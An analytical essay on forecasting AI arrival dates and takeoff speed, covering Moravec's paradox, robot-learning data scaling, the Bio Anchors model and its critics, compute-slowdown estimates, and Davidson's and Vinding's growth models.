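In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. AI researchers find neither kind interesting and mostly discuss tasks where people and machines differ. Any sample chosen that way will seem to confirm the paradox. He also argues that reasoning is easy for machines only in closed domains such as chess, and that open-ended reasoning in law or science is still unsolved.

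His objection refutes the paradox as a general law. But a forecaster who wants to know whether plumbing will be automated later than programming isn't choosing tasks because they interest researchers, and can look directly at the evidence from robots.

Narayanan's history of computer vision is more useful to forecasters. People cited vision as a prime example of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, but the breakthrough came only when researchers ran them on graphics chips. A perceptual skill that had seemed out of reach became feasible largely because of more compute.

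### Brain estimates and the senses

Much of the brain's activity serves perception and movement, so a forecaster interested only in cognitive abilities might subtract that part from an estimate of the brain's computation, but nobody knows how much to subtract. The cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but most of these have very few connections. It also contributes to language and thought.

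If a cognitive system could do without 90% of the brain's computation, which is a generous assumption, Cotra's lifetime anchor would fall tenfold. At the growth rate in Bio Anchors, that brings the forecast date forward by two and a half years. Her neural-network anchors would fall further, because their formula includes both the computation needed to run the model and its number of parameters. Dividing both by ten reduces the requirement by 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63-fold, and brings the date forward by about four and a half years. The true saving may be smaller, because human reasoning probably builds on older perceptual abilities, as both Moravec and Narayanan believe.

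Moravec's own estimate raises a different problem because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per gram as the retina. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that the retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second, ten times his 1988 figure. But if evolution has refined vision far more than reasoning, as Moravec argued, a program might match the reasoning parts of the brain with less computation than this.

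The same argument implies that a machine may need more computation than the brain to match human physical skills. Erdil estimates that the brain's lifetime training takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, which is 50 to 5,000 times as much. Since frontier models also learn from far more data than a person does, Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, especially evolutionarily old perceptual and motor tasks. The ratio of machine compute to brain compute needed to match human performance would then vary by task. Cotra applied one ratio to the whole brain, so her estimate of the compute required may be too high for cognitive tasks and too low for physical ones.

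### Robot learning in 2025 and 2026

Robotics developers already have more compute than they use, unlike computer vision developers before 2012. In data up to mid-2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models for controlling robots that handle real objects typically used about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other fields. Even that 1% includes the earlier training of any language or vision model built into the robot's controller. The largest training effort specific to robotics, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, took about 10^23 FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

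Many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also train much larger models, so Epoch AI suspects that scarce data and hardware problems, not compute, limit the robot models. Its evidence about data is mostly the opinion of robotics experts. If the data shortage ended, developers could increase compute a hundredfold almost immediately, and robots might then improve quickly.

Robot data usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task. This is slow and ties up an expensive machine. The phone and electronics company Xiaomi avoided most of this by having people do tasks with handheld grippers fitted with cameras. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of these recordings, then on about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from robots. Another AI model captioned the recordings in about two weeks.

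To measure the effect of data, the team trained versions of the model on up to 20,000 hours of gripper recordings and tested them on four household jobs, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa. The jobs were in the robot training data, but the rooms and objects were new. The success rate was 26% with no gripper recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. The last doubling of the recordings added six percentage points. Roughly doubling the size of the model, from 5 to 10 billion parameters, added four points, so compute also helped.

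| Test of Xiaomi's model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Four familiar jobs in unfamiliar rooms | 75% |
| Four new jobs, after about nine hours of demonstrations each | 75% |
| Simulated kitchen, familiar single-step tasks | 80% |
| Simulated kitchen, familiar multi-step tasks | 57% |
| Simulated kitchen, unfamiliar multi-step tasks | 32% |
| RoboDojo, a harder simulated benchmark | 14% |
| RoboDojo, open-ended instructions only | 4% |

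These are a company's tests of its own product, and each of the four new jobs had only ten trials. Even so, progress has been rapid. A leading model from April 2025, π0.5, succeeded at the unfamiliar kitchen tasks 1.2% of the time.

A household robot that fails a quarter of the time isn't much use. In Xiaomi's experiment, failures fell from 47% to 25% as data increased eightfold, or by about a fifth with each doubling. If that trend continued, cutting failures to 5% would take about 4 million hours of recordings, and cutting them to 1% would take about 800 million. At $20 an hour, wages alone would come to $80 million and $16 billion respectively. This is a very rough extrapolation from one experiment with fixed methods, but it suggests that a large AI company could easily afford the data for a fairly good robot, while a highly reliable one will probably need better methods too.

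Other teams report similar trends. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates on three kinds of robot kept rising as recordings from real robots increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) used between 100 and 50,000 hours of first-person video of people, and found that each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A model trained first on video alone and then on robot data succeeded 92% of the time in tidy simulated scenes but 69% in randomised ones. A related model that also had robot data in the first stage of training scored 85% in the randomised scenes.

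*Teach and Grow* (2026) reports that varying the objects and settings in robot data often helps more than adding repetitions in the same conditions. *RoboJEPA* (2026) still calls scaling laws in robotics "largely an open question" because good data on physical interaction is scarce.

Developers can also use compute to generate robot training data in simulation, but objects behave differently in a simulator than in the world, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a project at the Allen Institute for AI, told Understanding AI that his team was betting that enough variety in the simulated data would close this gap. The team generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation. If that approach works generally, physical skill will depend on compute much as skill at Go did.

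### Brooks on touch

Brooks thinks most of the industry is collecting the wrong data. In his 2025 essay, he argues that deep learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record and transmit them in a form that kept what people need. No such technology exists for touch, yet the companies Figure and Tesla planned to teach humanoid robots mainly from video of people at work.

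A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. This takes her seven seconds normally, but about four times as long, with repeated fumbling, when her fingertips are anaesthetised. Brooks thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas robot developers mostly train robots to map sensor readings directly to the next movement. He expects the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

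Brooks has built robots for decades, though his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money. The match experiment shows that touch makes the task much easier, but the woman still lit the match without feeling in her fingertips. She also had a lifetime of practice with normal touch, so we can't infer from the video how well a machine could do after learning only from sight.

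Xiaomi's results count somewhat against Brooks. Its model uses camera images, instructions and the robot's own posture. After about ten hours of demonstrations, it refilled a printer with paper in seven of ten attempts, while the best rival succeeded in two. But Xiaomi's robots have simple grippers, and Brooks is talking about hands that can do whatever human hands do. His colleague Benjie Holson has proposed tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand or hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out.

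*The Curse of Precision* (2026) distinguishes breadth from precision, which explains part of the disagreement. Most research on scaling in robotics measures breadth, the ability to cope with new rooms and objects. Precision is largely separate, and a robot can generalise well while its movements remain inexact. Rising success at tidying sofas is therefore weak evidence about whether robots could wire a fuse box. Comparing otherwise identical robots trained with and without touch data would test Brooks's claim much better.

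### Borrowing human hands

An AI system that can't handle objects itself can instruct people to do so. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for beginners. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on a set of biology tasks, with no human guidance.

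The models had done very well on written biology tests, but access to them made no clear difference to how many people completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without). There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further through the procedures, and an analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows movements that text can only describe.

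The trial can't rule out a substantial effect on completion. Only nine people finished the core sequence, far fewer than expected, and Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial used models from mid-2025, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

Lack of manual skill doesn't fully explain the result either. Experts had thought one task would depend heavily on hands-on experience, but participants did unexpectedly well at it, and AI appeared to help most there. On another task, the models often gave wrong technical details, a problem with the advice that better models could correct. Novices were also poorly placed to notice these mistakes. A company that used AI to direct trained technicians would probably do better, though it would need enough technicians.

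### Cognitive and physical targets

How much any of this matters depends on what the forecaster is predicting.

| Target | What the machine must do physically |
|---|---|
| Davidson's share of cognitive tasks | Nothing |
| Metaculus's "weakly general" AI | Nothing |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Almost nothing, since it covers mainly non-physical occupations |
| Cotra's transformative model | Nothing by definition, but someone must do the physical work behind faster growth |
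| Metaculus's "general" AI | Direct a robot in assembling a model car |
| Nilsson's employment test, extended to all jobs | Everything from plumbing to surgery |

The objection doesn't affect the purely cognitive targets. For Cotra's target, its strength depends on whether people can do the physical work. Even if they can, physical production may limit how fast an economy grows.

If a target includes physical work, a forecaster needs to estimate how many hours of suitable data it requires as well as how much FLOP, and the date depends on which requirement developers meet later. The data requirement depends on how much physical work the target includes. A developer might train a robot to assemble one model car with a few dozen hours of demonstrations, but robots that replaced every plumber would need to work in a vast range of unfamiliar buildings, often by touch in places a camera can't see.

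## Effects on forecasts of arrival dates

Six years after Cotra released Bio Anchors, forecasters can compare its projected growth rates with what happened. They can't yet check its date for transformative AI, because nobody has trained a transformative model. But most of them now think its median of around 2050 is too late, and Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. The reasons it looks too late matter for judging the objections to compute-based forecasting, since some objections imply later dates and others earlier ones.

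### What Bio Anchors got wrong

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the error in Cotra and Davidson's forecasts to their estimate of algorithmic progress. In his 2026 retrospective, he reports that they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithmic progress of about 30% a year (1.3×), while Epoch AI's figure was 200% (3×). Their estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but they left out the lengthening of training runs.

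Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, and knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure such progress, a 2013 study of six fields. She assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist. Alexander thinks the benchmark instead understated progress, because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few gains left to find, and efficiency improves faster on hard tasks at the frontier.

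Alexander took his comparison from John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's takeoff model, but Crox gives different growth rates for effective compute, about 2.5× a year in Davidson's model and about 12× a year in Epoch AI's data. Alexander also gives 3.6× as Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone, so he may have put that figure in the wrong column. Or he may have averaged over a different period, which would change the rate because Cotra expected spending on the largest run to rise quickly to about $1 billion by 2025 and more slowly after that.

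The difference shifts the forecast arrival date by a decade. Alexander puts the gap to be closed at about twelve orders of magnitude, so the number of years needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude | Date, counting from the start of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year (forecast, in Crox's text) | 30.2 | 2050 |
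| 3.6× a year (forecast, in Alexander's) | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 10.7× a year (Epoch AI's data, in Alexander's) | 11.7 | 2031 |
| 12× a year (Epoch AI's data, in Crox's) | 11.1 | 2031 |

The 2.5× rate roughly reproduces Cotra's median, so it probably describes her forecast better. It also divides the error more evenly between physical compute and algorithmic progress. The settings Crox lists for Davidson's model imply that physical compute would grow about 1.9× a year, whereas Epoch AI found 4× to 5×. The implied yearly multiple is therefore too low by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6, about as large as the error in algorithmic progress (a factor of 2.3).

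### What the corrected date depends on

Crox's recalculation gives a date of around 2030, which Alexander says "matches the current vibes". Alexander attributes this date to putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. But Crox made two changes, and the growth rates account for only part of the shift.

| Settings in Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
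| Faster growth in compute and efficiency | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement comes from Crox's judgement of current systems. He guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and estimated their effective compute at 10^27 FLOP, measured against the methods of 2022. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, Crox arrived at 2 × 10^32 FLOP for full automation, compared with 10^36 in the original. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. His 2030 date is a mean, and his scenarios, which also vary how quickly growth slows, give dates from 2026 to 2035.

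The revised date doesn't confirm the original model. Crox had to lower the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude to reach it, and the "vibes" it matches are other people's forecasts, many of which rely on the same Epoch AI data.

The growth correction also assumes that compute and algorithmic progress are separate multipliers. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that they aren't, the 3× a year for algorithmic progress isn't independent of compute, and part of it doesn't apply to a requirement stated for 2020 methods. With physical compute growing 3.6× a year, total growth would cover the twelve orders of magnitude by about 2036 at Patel and Han's rate of 1.57× a year for recipes and data together, or by 2027 at Ho's guess of 10×.

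We can use Cotra's anchors to test these rates. Grok 4 was trained in 2025 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 3× a year, five years of progress makes that equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above the median of the lifetime anchor (10^28) but well below that of the short-horizon anchor (10^31). At 10× a year, it is equivalent to 5 × 10^31 FLOP, which is above both medians. If the faster rate were right and applied to Cotra's target, and short training horizons were enough, a transformative model would more likely than not have been affordable by 2025. Nobody trained one, so at least one of these assumptions is probably wrong.

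Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor for another reason. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains is how long a professional needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Alexander points out that models' time horizons have passed the range of seconds and are now moving through hours, but the models have not become AGI. However, Cotra's horizon measures the wait for feedback during training, not the length of a task. If a model that learned mostly from next-word prediction, with almost immediate feedback, can finish tasks lasting hours, that is evidence that training with short horizons can produce the ability to do much longer tasks.

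Alexander has better support for his claim that the choice of anchors mattered less than the growth rates. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. He can't tell whether averaging worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

### The critics and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive by estimating the resources needed to build it with known methods, because its builders will probably use a method that nobody has found yet. In that case, Cotra's figures for parameters and training examples might describe properties that the first successful design doesn't have. He compared her with Moravec, who had estimated the hardware well enough but had no basis for assuming that it would yield a mind.

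Yudkowsky also proposed testing the model on the past. If efficiency doubles only every two to three years, a developer restricted to pre-Transformer methods should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. Yudkowsky doubted this, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest he was right. Their fitted lines put the Transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs at about 77× for the training runs of 2017. A change of method can therefore raise efficiency much more than a smooth average suggests, at least in large training runs.

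Yudkowsky's prediction about existing methods has been less accurate. He suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, and its successors, which are still Transformers, have horizons of hours. Developers did add reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so they haven't tested the exact design he described. Epoch AI finds that its index of frontier capability has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Alexander considers these additions too small a change to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. They still changed the rate of progress, and Cotra's model had no variable for them.

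Yudkowsky's judgement about the arrival date looks better than Cotra's. He argued that AI would arrive before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken an upper limit for a prediction. Once a developer can afford to train a transformative model by brute force, he argued, someone may do so or use any cheaper method discovered by then. New methods would therefore bring the date forward, and the brute-force date would remain useful as a soft upper limit. Cotra had made this argument herself, but she also saw obstacles that could make her dates too early. According to Astral Codex Ten, she compromised between these considerations by treating her dates as a central estimate.

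The bound holds only if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, while Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would, given decades to improve the methods and training environments. Evidence from the last few years supports Karnofsky's view. Even so, a bound near 2050 is little help in choosing between forecasts of 2030 and 2045.

They also argued over "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was thirty years away, and Yudkowsky suspected that a model with so many adjustable inputs had simply reproduced a comfortable answer. Karnofsky replied that his median was forty years away, and that others who used the same analysis had medians of fifteen years or less. The same model can therefore produce very different forecasts, depending on the inputs its users choose.

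Jennifer Lin challenged the bound on different grounds in a 2022 review. She gave reasons to doubt that the architectures of the time would scale to AGI. If they don't, the fallback is the evolution anchor, which assumes that a developer with 10^41 FLOP could in principle repeat evolution's search. But the developer would also need a defined set of architectures to search, and nobody knows how to specify one that contains an architecture capable of general intelligence and is easy enough to search. If Lin is right, even the largest anchor doesn't give a latest date, because a developer could have all the compute that evolution used and still have nothing suitable to run. Her objection is weaker if current architectures turn out to be good enough, since nobody would then need to repeat evolution.

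Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, thought the complexity of Cotra's report hid its dependence on a few inputs. He called the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. If it continues long enough, developers can eventually afford any amount of computing, however absurd. He mentioned almost as an aside that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist stressed the wrong input, since developers seem likely to reach AGI before Moore's law fails, but was right that one or two inputs determine the result.

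Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the Bio Anchors model overconfident because it used single values for hardware price trends and algorithmic progress. Nearly all the spread in its forecast dates came from uncertainty about how much compute would be required. If effective compute instead grows by between 0.2 and 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes between 20 and 60 years, and 30 years at the central rate of 0.4. Uncertainty about growth therefore makes both early and late dates more likely, and it extends the range further on the late side. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by today's typical median date, so its range was probably too narrow, at least at the early end.

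### Which way each objection moves the date

Critics of compute-based forecasts are often taken to be arguing for later dates, but several of their objections point elsewhere.

| Objection | What happens to the calculation | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs another input, such as data on physical skills | Arrival is the later of two dates | The same or later |
| Someone may find a cheaper method | Arrival is the earlier of two dates | The same or earlier |
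| The method can't reach the target | Enough compute is no longer enough | Later, or no date |
| "Human-level" is vague | A range replaces the threshold | Wider range, similar median |
| Growth rates are uncertain | A range replaces each rate | Wider range, stretched towards late dates |
| Algorithmic progress depends on compute | One trend drives the other | Later if compute slows, earlier if it speeds up |

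A missing input delays arrival only if it is the last to become available. Suppose developers will have enough compute to automate some physical job in 2031 and enough robot data in 2036. The job can be automated in 2036, and cheaper chips won't change that date unless they help to produce the data. If developers didn't have enough compute until 2050, the wait for robot data would cause no delay. Correcting Bio Anchors makes the compute date earlier, so it is more likely that something other than compute is delaying AI. The objections about culture and physical skill are therefore more important than they were in 2020.

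If compute and data are both required, and each has an independent 50% chance of being sufficient by 2035, the chance that both are sufficient by then is 25%. The median arrival date is therefore later than 2035, even though the median for each input is 2035. The chance approaches 50% if the same events bring both inputs, as when developers use compute to generate the data. If there are instead two alternative routes, each with an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%. A forecaster who accepts both Karnofsky's argument and the case for a missing input has to weigh these effects against each other, and the resulting date could be earlier or later.

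The link between compute and algorithms affects the forecast date only when the growth rate of compute changes. Suppose effective compute must still grow by six orders of magnitude, and that physical compute has been growing 3.6× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×. The growth of physical compute then halves on a logarithmic scale, to 1.9× a year.

| Case | Growth in effective compute | Years to cross 6 orders of magnitude |
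|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10.8× | 5.8 |
| Slowdown, efficiency unaffected | 5.7× | 7.9 |
| Slowdown, half of efficiency growth depends on compute | 4.3× | 9.4 |
| Slowdown, all of it depends on compute | 3.3× | 11.6 |

A forecaster who treats the two as separate expects a delay of about two years, but the delay is nearly six years if they are fully linked.

### Estimates of a compute slowdown

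In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate how much slower compute growth would delay increases in METR's time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew exponentially. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by using compute for experiments. λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. In models of this kind, when growth is steady, the exponential growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is λ/β times that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore eventually halves that of algorithmic efficiency too, as in the last row of the table.

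In the paper's main projection, a compute slowdown delays a one-week horizon by two years relative to the existing trend. Longer horizons are delayed more because the shortfall builds up over time. If each further increase in compute also extends the horizon by less than the one before, the delay for a one-week horizon grows to seven years. This assumption adds five years to the delay, more than the slowdown causes in the main projection, but the paper describes its evidence for diminishing returns as weak.

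The model also assumes that research can't keep accelerating without more compute, which is disputed. Nor does it easily explain 2024, when progress on time horizons sped up as reasoning models arrived, even though training runs had not begun to grow correspondingly faster. Some of the extra progress may have come from compute that developers moved into experiments and post-training, a shift that is hard for outsiders to observe.

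### Earlier predictions that compute would falter

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued in a 2022 report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, that compute could not keep growing at the pace of the previous decade. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that popularised deep learning in 2012. They expected growth to slow because of the cost of training, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors, and thought it might already have begun to. By their extrapolation, keeping up the earlier pace would cost more than the GDP of the United States after about 2026. Vinding relied on their report in a 2023 appendix, where he suggested that growth in the compute of the largest models had been declining since around 2018 and would continue to decline gradually.

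A rough calculation supports them on the growth rate. A 600,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2020 works out to between five and six times a year. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, training compute grew about 1,700-fold, or 4.3× a year. If the unconfirmed reports about GPT-6 Astra's training time are right, it used at most 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. That implies growth of at most 4.2× a year since GPT-3, or about 3.8× if its chips ran at half their rated speed. Growth therefore slowed, but only from more than five times a year to about four.

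The supply of chips shows no sign of slowing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips, so a jump this large is unlikely every quarter.

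The predictions were less accurate about what would follow. Lohn and Musser expected researchers to turn from brute force towards specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The leading companies instead kept building larger general models and spent heavily on post-training. Vinding's appendix suggested that AI growth might already have peaked, but Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster since 2024. So far, AI progress has not slowed, even though compute growth has slowed slightly.

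Crox expects the more serious limits to come after 2030. At current growth rates, the data centres needed to train and run a new generation of models would by then cost close to $1 trillion, which he thinks investors would pay only if AGI seemed very near. He expects the physical limits to come later, with energy becoming a serious constraint at around 10^29 FLOP, data at 10^30 and communication within data centres at 10^31. In his central scenario, compute growth therefore falls from 4× a year to 2.5× by about 2029. Algorithmic progress also slows, but only half as much, which in effect assumes that the two are partly linked.

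### How forecasters use compute now

Some forecasters have kept the structure of Cotra's model but dropped its biological comparisons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used his own probability distribution for the compute required. Crox derived his requirement from what current systems can do. Both approaches still need a requirement in FLOP and a rate at which efficiency multiplies compute.

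Other forecasts start from a trend in capabilities and use compute to adjust it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the rate depicted in the scenario. If it continued at that rate, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The delay is shorter than Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's, partly because the events are closer. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding is 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's is in the early 2030s.

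A forecast can also cover compute alone. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Such a forecast helps a regulator estimate how many models a compute threshold would cover, and it requires no assumption about what those models will be able to do.

Extrapolating time horizons produces a forecast without using compute figures, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate a brain's computation or decide how much progress was due to algorithms. METR estimates each model's horizon from 228 tasks and plots it against the model's release date. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* identifies the use of human time as the plot's main idea, because it expresses capability in units that people understand. However, extending the trend line assumes that whatever drove it will continue, including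 the growth in compute, so the forecast doesn't account for a slowdown in that growth.

A horizon forecast also needs a threshold. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team guessed AI could seriously improve itself once its horizon reached a few weeks to a few months, though the equivalent on METR's chart might be quite different. If the horizon starts at one working day and doubles every seven months, it reaches one working month in 2.6 years and one working year in 4.6 years. If it doubles every five months, it reaches them in 1.8 and 3.3 years.

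## Effects on forecasts of takeoff speed

Extrapolating a constant doubling time assumes that AI won't change the pace of AI research. If AI systems take over much of that research, each doubling could come sooner than the last. Forecasters can also agree on when takeoff begins but disagree on how long it lasts. For example, two forecasters may both expect AI to be able to do a fifth of all cognitive work in 2032, while one expects it to be able to do all of it by 2033 and the other by 2060.

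### How Davidson gets to three years

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that employers would profit from the change and could reorganise for it within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run a replacement for everyone doing the tasks. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. With a starting point of 5%, a single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach it, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

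His best guess is that the milestones are four orders of magnitude apart in effective compute, with anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is weak and mixed. Some people can do far more jobs than others, even though human brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. But AI abilities are more uneven than human ones, so the last tasks could need far more compute than the first.

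The time needed to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. With human effort alone, Davidson expects it to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Growth then falls to 0.4, because the largest training run can't keep taking a bigger share of the world's AI chips. At an average of 0.5, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

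A fuller simulation of human investment, with bottlenecks that this simple version ignores, lengthens takeoff to about twelve years. Davidson then adds the effects of AI, which does a growing share of the research on software and chips. AI also raises economic output, which provides more money for training runs. The faster progress leads to more automation, and takeoff shortens to about five years.

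Finally, he runs the simulation many times, varying the uncertain inputs. The gap can't be very wide if AGI needs little compute, and excluding combinations that break this rule lowers the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. AI research may also be easier to automate than other work, which would start the feedback earlier.

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple version, human effort only | 8 years |
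| Fuller simulation, human effort only | About 12 years |
| Fuller simulation with AI's contribution | About 5 years |
| Median after varying the inputs | About 3 years |

The simulated takeoffs have a median length of three years, and the middle 80% last between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson keeps the same median but widens the range to between 0.3 and 20 years, using his own judgment to account for sudden advances and delays in deployment that the model leaves out.

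### Which assumptions matter most

AI's contribution to research makes the largest difference, cutting twelve years to five. An illustration of Davidson's shows why he expects it to be so powerful. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, so that a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, further improvements may be a hundred times harder to find, and a doubling will take 4 million. But a developer who has just spent four months training AGI with 10^32 FLOP could use a tenth of the same computing power to run about 100 million copies, each as productive as a person. They would supply 4 million researcher-years in about two weeks. (Davidson gives the time as about a month.)

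This works only if 100 million researchers can divide up the work as easily as 20,000 can, and if they don't have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

The length of takeoff also depends on the width of the gap. In the simple version, each order of magnitude adds two years, so the plausible range of one to eight orders of magnitude gives takeoffs of two to sixteen years. Davidson's growth rates also look low now. If effective compute grows 10.7× a year, the rate Alexander took from Epoch AI's data, it crosses four orders of magnitude in 3.9 years without any contribution from AI. At Patel and Han's slower rate for methods and data, with compute growing 3.6× a year, it takes 5.3 years. A fairly short takeoff therefore no longer requires strong feedback, so long as compute keeps growing at its recent pace.

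Davidson's model has no separate input for data or training environments, so it could underestimate how long the last tasks take to automate if they depend on professional knowledge that nobody has recorded. Physical skills matter less because both milestones cover only cognitive work, but building chip factories and power stations still takes physical labour.

### Vinding's two models of growth

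Vinding contrasts two models of what limits economic growth. In the first, human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck, so the economy could start doubling every few months or weeks once machines surpass that ability. In the second, cognitive ability is one of many bottlenecks, including energy, materials, instruments and factories, so removing it alone leaves growth roughly on its existing path. Vinding thinks the second model is more plausible.

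Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software, hardware production and energy would soon hold them back. He borrows software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which designs its chips on computers that contain its earlier chips, so each generation helps produce the next. This feedback has not caused runaway growth, and Naam observes that large technology companies tend to grow more slowly as they get bigger.

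Vinding's main evidence is that economic growth has slowed even as computers have become superhuman at more tasks. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s but only about 3% in the 2010s. He says this is the first time in history that the economy has grown more slowly after three doublings than before them. Progress in hardware has slowed too. By the early 2020s, the fastest supercomputer was about a tenth as fast as it would have been if the trend from 1993 to 2013 had continued, and processor speeds, disk prices and energy efficiency were also improving more slowly.

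The economic slowdown is poor evidence against the first model. World population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s and a little over 1% in the 2010s, which accounts for nearly half of the fall in economic growth. Economists who think growth depends on the number of people producing ideas would also expect slower population growth to slow invention. AI systems that could do researchers' work would reverse that slowdown by adding to the number of researchers.

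The first model also does not imply that partial automation should already have caused rapid growth. Suppose a research project has steps that must be done in order, and machines do some of them instantly.

| Share of the work that machines do instantly | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 99% | 100× |
| 100% | No limit from the remaining work |

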